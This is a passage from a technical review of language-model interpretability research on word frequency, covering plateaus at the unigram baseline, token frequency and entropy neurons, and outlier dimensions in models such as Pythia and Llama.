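| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The output-first order did as well as ordinary joint training on five of six small tasks. The exception required finding two symbols and used a network with four attention heads. Some of those heads may have started with useful output weights by chance, so their attention could begin learning immediately.

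All symbols are equally common in the string-finding task, so the lag does not depend on skewed frequencies. The proof shows why attention can be learned late, leaving a period in which the output layer has little context to use. It does not show that a network learns word frequencies first, because the task has no frequency differences to learn.

Im and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the usual next-token loss, gives a similar order. After s steps, the output matrix has grown in proportion to sη. The value matrices, which determine what attention passes on, have grown roughly as (sη)²/2, and the matrices that determine where attention looks have grown roughly as (sη)⁴/8. If sη is 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. They multiply different statistics of the text, so their ratios are only a rough guide to the relative sizes of the weights.

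The proof assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset and no feed-forward layers. Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer network trained on short children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. After 30 passes through the data, the learned and predicted weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The researchers could not compare the weights directly in Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers, but the similarities between tokens early in training agreed strongly with the theory. Although this evidence comes from real pretraining, it supports the predicted associations between tokens more than the exact speeds.

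*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had also found that attention was slower to develop. A two-layer network trained on artificial sequences quickly learned bigrams that held throughout the data, but took longer to form an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

### Repeated outputs while the loss stands still

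Gopalani and Hu's experiments provide the strongest evidence that attention holds learning back. In their main task, a one-layer transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. The network quickly learns to copy this number, but its loss then barely changes until it suddenly drops.

During this plateau, the network mostly repeats itself. After about 50 training steps, about 80% of its outputs are identical to the output that follows, and the average cosine similarity between hidden states at different positions reaches about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150, attention gradually shifts towards the correct positions, while the loss hardly changes.

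Gopalani and Hu then changed the strength of the attention at the right positions. Multiplying it by ten from the start made the network learn faster and limited the average cosine to about 0.6, while weakening it prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the trained attention weights and embeddings, there was no significant plateau. Giving it the trained feed-forward layer or embeddings without the attention weights did not remove the plateau.

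The numbers in this task are about equally common, so the repetition does not come from a preference for frequent tokens. The similarity of the hidden states links it to the frequency phase. If the hidden states were exactly parallel, the final normalisation layer would remove any difference in length, and the network would make the same prediction in every context. For real text, the best such prediction is the unigram distribution.

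Early in training, Pythia shows both effects. Its hidden states are nearly parallel, and many of its answers repeat a single token, such as a line break. Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention during Pythia's training, so their evidence that attention controls these effects comes from small networks. They also leave open why attention learns slowly in their tasks.

### Stationary points at simple solutions

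A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, or a saddle point, where some small changes do. Training tends to slow down near either.

*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) found both at the frequency baseline for sequences of zeros and ones. In one example, a one follows a zero with probability 0.5 and a zero follows a one with probability 0.8, so ones make up 38% of the sequence. Predicting a one with 38% probability at every position gives a loss of 0.96 bits, while basing the prediction on the current symbol gives 0.89.

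A one-layer transformer often stayed at the frequency baseline if it used the same vector to read a symbol and to predict it, which is called weight tying. Makkuva and colleagues proved that, with weight tying, the baseline is a local minimum whenever the two switching probabilities add up to more than 1. Intuitively, when the tied weights are small, reading a 1 directly raises the score for predicting another 1, because a vector's product with itself is positive. In this sequence, reading a 1 should lower that score, so small steps away from the baseline make the predictions worse.

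Without weight tying, the same point is a saddle, and training reached the correct probabilities. In the experiments, networks with two or more layers also reached them, after their loss plateaued at the entropy of the symbol frequencies. That plateau is a small-scale frequency phase, but its occurrence in deeper networks has been observed, not proved. In a follow-up, *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved that the starting weights and the switching probabilities determine whether a one-layer network reaches the best solution or a local minimum.

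When each symbol depended on the symbol two places before it, transformers of every tested depth stayed at the frequency baseline if they could attend to the full sequence. A one-layer transformer learned the correct probabilities when it could attend to only the last 40 symbols, but not when it could attend to the last 100.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a general condition for a stationary point. The gradient is zero if a network predicts the correct probabilities given only the last few tokens, and small weight changes affect its log-probabilities in a way that also depends only on those tokens. Ignoring earlier tokens still causes errors, but these average to zero for each recent context, so they cancel in the gradient.

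The frequency baseline uses no recent tokens, so the condition requires a small change in a weight to have the same effect in every context. An output bias meets it exactly. A row of the unembedding matrix meets it only if all hidden states are the same; otherwise, the context part ηp(w)d_w remains. In an ordinary language model, the frequency baseline is therefore nearly stationary only while the hidden states carry little usable information about the next token.

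In Varre and colleagues' main theorem, each sequence follows its own randomly chosen rules, and the unigram solution counts tokens within that sequence rather than over the whole training text. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, solutions using too few preceding tokens become stationary as the sequences and the weights grow without limit. In an experiment with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens, both attention heads first spread their attention evenly over earlier positions, then both focused on the previous token, and finally one moved to the token before it. Each change followed a plateau. The theorem explains why training can slow down at such solutions, but does not predict when training reaches them or how long it stays there.

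Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied what determines the order of learning. In their task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some with more influence than others. All the attention heads first learned the most influential group, and individual heads later moved to the others. Larger differences in influence made the stages more distinct. Yüksel et al. proved that learning proceeds in stages for a simplified regression problem, not for the transformer itself. By analogy, a model would learn word frequency early because doing so greatly reduces the loss, by about 4.7 bits per token in the 50,000-token vocabulary that follows Zipf's law.

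In real pretraining, the evidence for a plateau at the unigram distribution is weak. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia's loss kept falling throughout the frequency phase, so any slowdown there was far milder than in the toy tasks. Liu points to another group's training runs without learning-rate warm-up, in which the loss fell quickly and then became slightly "sticky" at about 7.5 nats. This is close to 7.57 nats, the unigram entropy of a 50,304-token vocabulary that follows Zipf's law exactly. Liu suggests that large early steps may draw the network to a saddle point where its predictions match the word frequencies, but calls this only a hypothesis. Real token frequencies depart from Zipf's law, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

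## Neurons that move predictions towards or away from word frequency, 2024–2026

A trained model no longer predicts words according to their overall frequency in every context, but its output tends to be closer to those frequencies (the unigram distribution) when it is uncertain. In the last layer of three small models, researchers found individual neurons that shift the output towards or away from the unigram distribution, which they named token frequency neurons. The one they studied most closely shifts the output by suppressing common words, which may mean that the rest of the model favours those words too strongly.

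### Uncertainty and the unigram distribution

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared Pythia 410M's predictions at 10,000 positions in web text with the unigram distribution, meaning the token frequencies in its training corpus, the Pile. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Predictions with higher entropy tended to have a smaller KL divergence from the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues describe this distribution as the model's default when uncertainty is high.

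The correlation alone does not establish this, because a sharp prediction is usually far from any broad distribution. In the earlier four-word language, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, a prediction of 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.02 bits and a divergence from the word frequencies of 1.57 bits. Uniform guessing has an entropy of 2 bits and a divergence of 0.25 bits. A model that defaulted to uniform guesses would therefore show much the same correlation. Also measuring the divergence from the uniform distribution would help distinguish the two defaults.

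### Finding a token frequency neuron

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block of thousands of neurons. At each position in the text, neuron i computes a number, its activation n_i, and adds n_i times a fixed output vector o_i to the hidden state x. Stolfo and colleagues studied the last layer, where only the final normalisation layer and the unembedding matrix separate the neurons from the logits.

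They first turned the word frequencies into a direction among the logits. For each token w,

v(w) = log p(w) − average of log p over the vocabulary

Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens over rare ones, and subtracting it does the opposite. Subtracting the average from v's entries makes them sum to zero, which removes the part that would shift all logits equally without changing the probabilities.

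They then fixed one neuron at its average activation n̄_i, which gives a new hidden state:

x′ = x + (n̄_i − n_i) o_i

Let l be the original logits and l′ the logits computed from x′. The next step restores the original component along v and leaves the rest of the change in place:

l″ = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²] v

Finally, they averaged two changes in loss over the text, |loss(l) − loss(l′)| and |loss(l) − loss(l″)|. If restoring the frequency component removes most of the change, the neuron acts mainly by favouring or suppressing common tokens. The share of its effect that depends on frequency is one minus the ratio of the remaining change to the full change.

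In the four-word language, with base-2 logarithms, v is (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75). Suppose that the third word comes next, and that fixing a neuron changes the logits from (1, 0, 2, 0) to (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0):

| | Logits | Component l · v | Probability of word 3 | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2, 0 | −0.25 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Neuron fixed at its average | 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
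| Frequency component restored | 1.05, −0.09, 1.77, 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Holding the neuron fixed raises the loss by 0.40 nats, but only 0.13 nats of that increase remain after the restoration. About 68% of the neuron's effect at this position therefore depends on frequency. The averages use absolute values, so they measure the size of a neuron's effect, not whether it helps.

Stolfo and colleagues ran the test on 100 sequences of 256 tokens. In Pythia 410M, they found neurons that clearly changed the divergence from the unigram distribution and owed much of their effect to frequency. That share was about 0.6 for some neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. For some other neurons it was negative, meaning the effect grew after the restoration. These neurons' push along the frequency direction partly cancels their other effects.

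### A neuron that suppresses common words

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the unigram distribution when it is more active. It also raises the entropy and increases the loss where the model's top prediction is correct. It has these effects even though its output vector has a negative component along the frequency direction, which lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones.

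Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. If other parts of the model overpredict common tokens, shifting predictions towards rare tokens brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

A model without any such error could produce the same result, however. Suppose that neuron 417 subtracts half of each word's log-frequency from its logit, and apply this to two predictions that are both exactly right for their contexts:

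| Prediction before | Prediction after | Entropy in bits | Divergence from unigram in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.12, 0.09, 0.09 | 1.02 → 1.35 | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.86, 0.05 | 1.02 → 0.82 | 1.57 → 2.10 |

Suppressing common words moves the output away from the unigram distribution and makes it more confident when the context points to a rare word. When the context points to the most common word, suppressing common words moves the output towards the unigram distribution and makes the prediction worse, because the context justified that word's high probability.

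The detailed results for neuron 417 come from positions where the model's top guess was right. Many of those guesses are probably common words, as in the upper row of the table. Stolfo and colleagues also found that the neuron can have the opposite effect and make the model more confident. They gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact repeat, so that it could predict the second half by copying. Neuron 417 became more active in the repeat, and holding its activation down raised the entropy. The neuron may sharpen predictions here because copying often makes a rare word very likely, as in the lower row of the table, but nobody has tested this.

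Confirming the inference would require comparing the model's predictions with the tokens that follow. One could collect all the positions where the model gives a common token a probability of about 30%, for example, and check whether the token follows in 30% of them. The test should be repeated with the neuron set to zero, because the rest of the model may overpredict common words even if the neuron's correction leaves the full model well balanced. Fixing the neuron at its average instead would keep its average push against common words. Michaelov and colleagues' regression leaves the same question open.

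### Entropy neurons change confidence across all tokens

Most of Stolfo and colleagues' paper concerns entropy neurons, which also change a model's confidence but do not single out common or rare tokens. Their output vectors are long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, these are about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state. An active entropy neuron makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation layer divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

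Halving the logits turns the prediction 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.05 into about 0.19, 0.13, 0.54 and 0.13. The words keep the same ranking, but the divergence from the unigram distribution falls from 1.57 to 0.64 bits. A change in this divergence is therefore not enough to identify a token frequency neuron without the restoration step. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons changed the divergence considerably more than token frequency neurons did.

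Entropy neurons can affect confidence much more than loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) held the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium constant. This lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%.

The effects of entropy neurons are not entirely independent of particular tokens. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* found that the directions the unembedding matrix amplifies least carry much of the difference between the two most likely tokens. Changing the hidden state along these directions altered predictions several times as much as random changes of the same length, even with the normalisation scale held constant. An entropy neuron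 may therefore directly influence the choice between the two most likely tokens.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports that two of the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small promote particular tokens. They belong to a group of five last-layer neurons that are nearly always active together, typically at word fragments and other places where the next token is unclear. All five promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. Such a group would help explain why uncertain predictions are close to the word frequencies, but removing it raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The two neurons can promote these tokens and still be entropy neurons, because even a neuron with a tiny direct effect on the logits favours some tokens over others.

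### Neurons that matter most for rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) adopted the method of fixing one last-layer neuron at its average activation, but ranked neurons by how much this changed the loss on rare tokens. In Pythia 410M, the top 1.7% (about 70 neurons) had more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. This group emerged gradually during training. Some of its neurons made rare tokens more likely, and others made them less likely.

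*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) extended the work to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. About 1% of last-layer neurons stood out for rare tokens, and no such group appeared for common tokens. These neurons' activations also varied together more than those of randomly chosen neurons.

Rare-token neurons are not necessarily token frequency neurons. The ranking omits the restoration step, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that favours rare tokens as a class from one that changes overall confidence or promotes a few particular words. Both a neuron like 417 and an entropy neuron could therefore rank highly.

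The papers argue that rare-token neurons are spread through the layer and do not form separate modules. A module here is a set of neurons whose activations are more related to each other than to those of other neurons, since positions within a layer have no meaning. In *Distributed Specialization*, rare-token neurons in five models scored between 0.27 and 0.39 on a measure of this grouping, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, which the paper counts as evidence against modules. But the score was higher in all five, so this leaves the question open. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, used a different score and found no difference from random groups in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 410M. This is better evidence that the neurons are spread out, though Liu describes the findings as correlational.

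Both papers also looked for attention heads that serve rare tokens specifically and found none. Disabling a single head changed the activity of the rare-token neurons only slightly, but disabling every head in a layer reduced it by 42–50%.

Finding different components for rare and common tokens is not enough to prove that a model processes them differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands. For each band, they searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone. The sets differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for one band generally worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the performance. Their analysis treats each feed-forward block as one component, so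 it does not rule out specialised neurons inside the block. It does show that studies comparing components also need to test whether those found for rare tokens work on common ones, and vice versa.

### Small models and single neurons

The evidence for token frequency neurons comes from GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but the test for token frequency neurons also requires word frequencies from the training text, which few developers publish. For GPT-2 small, the researchers had to estimate the frequencies from 500 million tokens of a similar web collection.

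Testing one neuron at a time can also miss a mechanism that several neurons share. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. One group of six promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". With most other feed-forward neurons in the same layers switched off, removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions (average divergence from the original of 0.06 to 0.07), while removing all six raised the divergence to 4.56. If several neurons share the adjustment for word frequency in the same way, holding the activation of one neuron constant at a time would make all of them look unimportant.

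About a fifth of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified suppress particular tokens, and these groups lie mostly in late layers. The search left out the last two layers, where the influence on each prediction appeared to be spread over more neurons. It therefore could not show whether Llama-3.1-8B has token frequency neurons like those Stolfo and colleagues found in the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that single coordinates of the hidden state can also carry a preference for common words, so this preference need not depend on individual neurons.

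## Outlier dimensions: a constant push towards common words, 2025–2026

In many large language models, a few coordinates of the last hidden state take extreme values for most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that in five of the eight models they tested, these outlier dimensions favour common words by about the same amount in every context. Where a rarer word is right, this push stays in place and the other coordinates outweigh it. (The paper appeared at a workshop in November 2025 under a longer title, which begins *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*.)

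### Extreme values for most inputs

The eight models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Macocco and colleagues took 50,000 fragments from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave each model the first 100 words of each fragment and had it predict the first token of the next word. They examined the hidden state after the final normalisation layer, the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits.

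In Pythia-12B, this vector has 5,120 coordinates, so the 50,000 fragments yield 256 million values. Macocco and colleagues ranked these by absolute size and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its value is extreme for at least half of the fragments. At most 102 coordinates could qualify, because each needs at least 25,000 of the 2.56 million extreme values. Pythia-12B has 36, and their typical size is almost ten standard deviations above the layer's average.

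Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that they serve the output rather than the computation leading up to it.

### Removing the outlier dimensions or keeping only them

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, then measured how often each model's top prediction was correct and how many different tokens it predicted. In a second test, they set all the other dimensions to zero instead.

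| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: outliers removed | Accuracy: only outliers | Distinct tokens: full model | Distinct tokens: outliers removed | Distinct tokens: only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
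| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, removing well under 1% of the coordinates lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in every model.

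With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and "a" for 5,015. OLMo-2 predicted "the" 21,532 times, and Llama-3 mostly predicted "in", a comma, an opening bracket or "and". Predicting "the" or "a" is sometimes right, since they make up 7.5% of the correct answers. With 36 random dimensions instead, Pythia-12B predicted about 7,250 different tokens and was almost never right.

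However, the outlier dimensions do not reproduce the unigram distribution by themselves. At the frequency baseline, the ten most common tokens would make up about a quarter of the correct answers, and each would have a surprisal of at most 4.7 nats under an exact Zipf's law. When Pythia-12B had only its outlier dimensions, three quarters of the correct answers had a surprisal of 8.0 nats or more. The median was 9.0, which is better than the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing but far from the baseline. Some of the favoured tokens, such as "large" and the word fragment "un" on Mistral's list, are also not especially common.

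Macocco and colleagues also compared how often a model predicts each token with how often the token occurs in WikiText-103. On logarithmic scales, the slope would be 1 if predictions were proportional to frequency. In Pythia-12B, it was 1.35 for the full model and 0.74 without the outlier dimensions. They conclude that the full model predicts common words too often, and that removing the outlier dimensions makes it predict them too rarely.

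The slope of 1.35 is weak evidence of an error, because it is based only on top predictions. Suppose "the" has a 30% chance of coming next in each of ten contexts, and every alternative is less likely. A perfect model would predict "the" all ten times, although the word would occur only about three times. The drop in slope, seen in every model except StableLM, is more informative because both versions of each model were tested on the same contexts.

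### How "States" wins against "the"

A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into two parts. With h the hidden state, u_w the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, and O the set of outlier dimensions,

logit of w = Σ_{i in O} h_i u_{w,i} + Σ_{i not in O} h_i u_{w,i}

When Pythia-12B predicts a common token such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together. A common token's unembedding row tends to have large entries at the outlier dimensions, with signs that match the hidden state. Matching signs give a positive product, so an outlier dimension can favour common words whether its value is positive or negative.

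A model could avoid predicting "the" everywhere in two ways. The outlier dimensions could change to lower the logit of "the" where it does not fit, or they could stay the same while the other dimensions raise the logit of a different word by more.

To distinguish these, Macocco and colleagues looked at all the contexts in which Pythia-12B predicts "States". In these contexts, the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", about as much as when the model predicts "the", and only a little to the logit of "States". Adding 5 to a token's logit makes it about 150 times as probable relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. The model still predicts "States" because the other coordinates add even more to its logit.

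Suppose the outlier dimensions add 5 to the logit of "the" and 1 to that of "States", and the other coordinates add 4 and 12. The totals are 9 and 13, so "States" is about 55 times as probable as "the". Without the outlier dimensions, "States" would still be the more probable word, by a factor of about 3,000.

The other tokens tested in Pythia-12B, including "period", "bridge" and "command", showed the same pattern, as did the other four models that push towards common words. In OLMo-2, the outlier dimensions lower the logits of all the tested tokens, but lower those of common words less. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so this still pushes the model towards common words.

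Macocco and colleagues chose test words that the model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions. In most of these cases the context clearly points to one word, so weakening the push towards common words would help little. A model might adjust the push more where "the" and a rarer word are about equally likely.

The paper's data show some sign of adjustment. The values of many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the word the model predicts, so they can't be strictly constant. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so these could be small variations around a large fixed value. Setting the dimensions to zero removes both the fixed value and the variation. Fixing them at their averages, as Stolfo and colleagues did with neurons, would remove only the variation and show how much it matters.

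Every correct prediction includes a component based on word frequency, so a constant push towards common words is not in itself a mistake. The outlier dimensions supply some of this component, and the other dimensions supply the rest of the prediction.

### Where the push comes from

Since the push barely depends on context, Macocco and colleagues looked for its source in the fixed weights. A feed-forward block ends with a matrix made up of the neurons' output vectors. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which this matrix produces its largest outputs. If one of these directions is concentrated in a few coordinates, many different activation patterns will produce large values in those coordinates.

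In the last layer of Pythia-12B, the top direction has 7 coordinates that are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 4 of them are outlier dimensions. The second direction has 43 such coordinates, and 25 of them are outlier dimensions. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one match among those 43.

The final normalisation layer adds to the effect. Outlier dimensions account for 16 of its 52 unusually large scaling factors and 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in its constant vector. Pythia's outlier dimensions therefore partly overlap with its constant vector, the component that favours common words in GPT-2. All these overlaps are correlations, and testing for a causal link directly would mean changing the weights and checking whether the outliers shrink.

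Llama-3, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 have no constant vector in the final normalisation layer. In Llama-3, only the feed-forward matrix appears to boost the outlier dimensions. Token frequency neurons write to the hidden state through the same matrix, so they could act partly through outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

Other research confirms that a network can produce a nearly constant vector from changing inputs. Cao, Huang and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model from scratch and studied the largest 0.1% of its activations (*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, 2026). Early in training, these activations came mainly from differences between tokens. Late in training, the average over all tokens accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical large activation in a deep layer.

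In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) measured how much of the average vector entering the feed-forward blocks comes from learned constants. The share was 52–84% in Pythia-410M, depending on the layer, and zero in three small models that have no such constants and compute the whole average vector from the text. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the twenty largest outlier coordinates of the last layer hold 10–23% of the average vector's squared length in the preceding layers, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. The average vector therefore overlaps with the outlier coordinates, but most of it lies outside them.

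This average vector also matters most for predicting common words. In a test on only 16 sentences, Tuomi removed the component of Phi-2's hidden states along their average direction at one middle layer. The loss rose by 0.88 nats where the next word was a function word, such as "the" or "of", and by 0.36 nats where it was a content word.

### An average state that remains when a bias is available

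*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* describes a recurrent model with a single hidden state vector, which one block updates after every token. Because there is only one state, its average is easy to examine. In a small version of the model, the average hidden state favoured common words. A learned output bias would be a simpler way to favour them, but adding one shortened the average hidden state by only 6%.

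In the version with 130 million parameters, the average of the states has a length of 107, while an individual state typically has a length of 132, so much of each state is the same whatever the text. Passing the average through the output layer gives a distribution whose most likely tokens are the comma, "and", "the", "in", "to" and "a". This distribution gets the most common words right, but its rank correlation with the token frequencies in the training text is 0.46, so it orders the vocabulary as a whole only roughly.

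The average state shares none of its top ten tokens with the average of the vectors the model uses to read its input, when both are decoded in the same way. The common words in the output must therefore come from what training did to the state, not just from averaging the input vectors.

The paper reports only one training run for each version and does not test how the predictions change when the average state is missing.

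### Massive activations and normalisation

Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, though both are extreme values in the hidden state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and concentrated at a single token position. An outlier dimension is large at most positions but much less extreme.

Massive activations also act differently from outlier dimensions. They arise mainly in the middle layers, at the first token or at punctuation marks, and a model usually has no more than four. They affect predictions indirectly, by drawing attention to tokens that contribute little, which lets an attention head do almost nothing when its output would not be useful. Outlier dimensions contribute directly to the logits. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight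 models when they applied another team's criterion for them.

In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu proposes another use for persistently large coordinates. A normalisation layer divides the hidden state by its overall size, so a few large coordinates make all the others smaller. If 36 of 5,120 coordinates are ten times as large as the rest, the rest shrink by 23%. A network could therefore scale the other coordinates by adjusting the large ones.

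This account is compatible with a push towards common words, since the same coordinates could do both. But rescaling cannot explain the results in the table above, because Macocco and colleagues set these coordinates to zero after normalisation. The other coordinates kept their size, and only the zeroed coordinates' direct contributions to the logits disappeared.

### The push develops after the frequency phase

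Pythia's public checkpoints show when the outlier dimensions appear. Macocco and colleagues repeated the removal test at 15 points in the training of Pythia-12B, including these:

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Still outliers at the end | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: outliers removed | Distinct tokens: full model | Distinct tokens: outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 667 | 671 |
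| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 2,774 | 2,790 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 5,168 | 5,322 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 6,071 | 6,463 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 6,105 | 6,756 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |

At step 500, the model predicted words such as "the", "that", "and" and "of" more often than they occurred. Yet it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference. Outlier dimensions became numerous at about step 3,000 or 4,000, long after the end of the frequency phase, which peaks by about step 256 in Pythia.

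The outlier dimensions therefore cannot have caused the frequency phase. The model first favours common words by other means, and the outlier dimensions contribute to this preference only later. Macocco and colleagues suggest that this frees the other dimensions for predicting from context. Accuracy and variety rise over the same period, but they were already rising before the outlier dimensions appeared.

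The change is also gradual. Removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Only 11 of the 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000 were still outliers in the finished model, so their function shifted from some dimensions to others during training. OLMo-2-13B also has public checkpoints, but the earliest one already behaves like the finished model.

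### OPT and Gemma, where the push is missing

OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outlier dimensions that hardly affect their predictions. In both models, these dimensions' contributions to the logits of common words add up to almost zero. OPT's four outlier dimensions are the most extreme of all, at 29 standard deviations above the average, so extreme values alone do not indicate a push towards common words. When only those four dimensions were kept, OPT predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments. Macocco and colleagues think "I" may be a default prediction when nothing else is left, rather than a word the outlier dimensions promote.

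Tuomi found a similar cancellation in two smaller OPT models, at the inputs to the feed-forward blocks. The average hidden state there strongly affects the neurons, but the constant in the normalisation layer has an almost exactly opposite effect. Six models from other families showed no such cancellation. OPT models may therefore generally build large constants and then cancel them, although nobody has traced the effect from those inputs to the logits.

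Macocco and colleagues do not establish the cause of the exceptions. One possible cause is weight tying, where the same matrix is used to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. According to their list of model properties, only OPT and Gemma, of the eight models, have it. In a tied model, a large entry in the output row for "the" also enters the hidden state whenever "the" appears in the input, which could make such entries a disadvantage. But two models are little evidence, and Gemma is also the only one of the eight trained to imitate another model. GPT-2 has tied weights too, and its normalisation constant still favours common words.

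### The length of a token's output vector

A token can get a high logit because its row in the unembedding matrix is long or points in nearly the same direction as the hidden state. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots the length of each row against the token's frequency in a collection of English text for two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied weights and one without, after 10,000 training steps.

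In both versions, rows get longer with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then get shorter, so the most common tokens do not have the longest rows. If these tokens get high logits in most contexts, the cause must be largely the direction of their rows, which is consistent with a steady push along a frequency direction or a few outlier dimensions.

The shape of the curve has a plausible explanation, though Lopardo and colleagues do not test one. Rare tokens receive few updates, so their rows stay close to their starting length. Moderately common tokens are nearly impossible in most contexts and very likely in a few, and a long row allows their probability to vary that much. Context can raise the probability of a very common token by only a small factor, so its row may not need to be as long.

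At this stage, by contrast, the untied model's input embeddings still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0 at all frequencies, close to their initial values. In the tied model, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix during the first 1,000 steps came from its output role, which explains why its curve resembles that of the untied output matrix.

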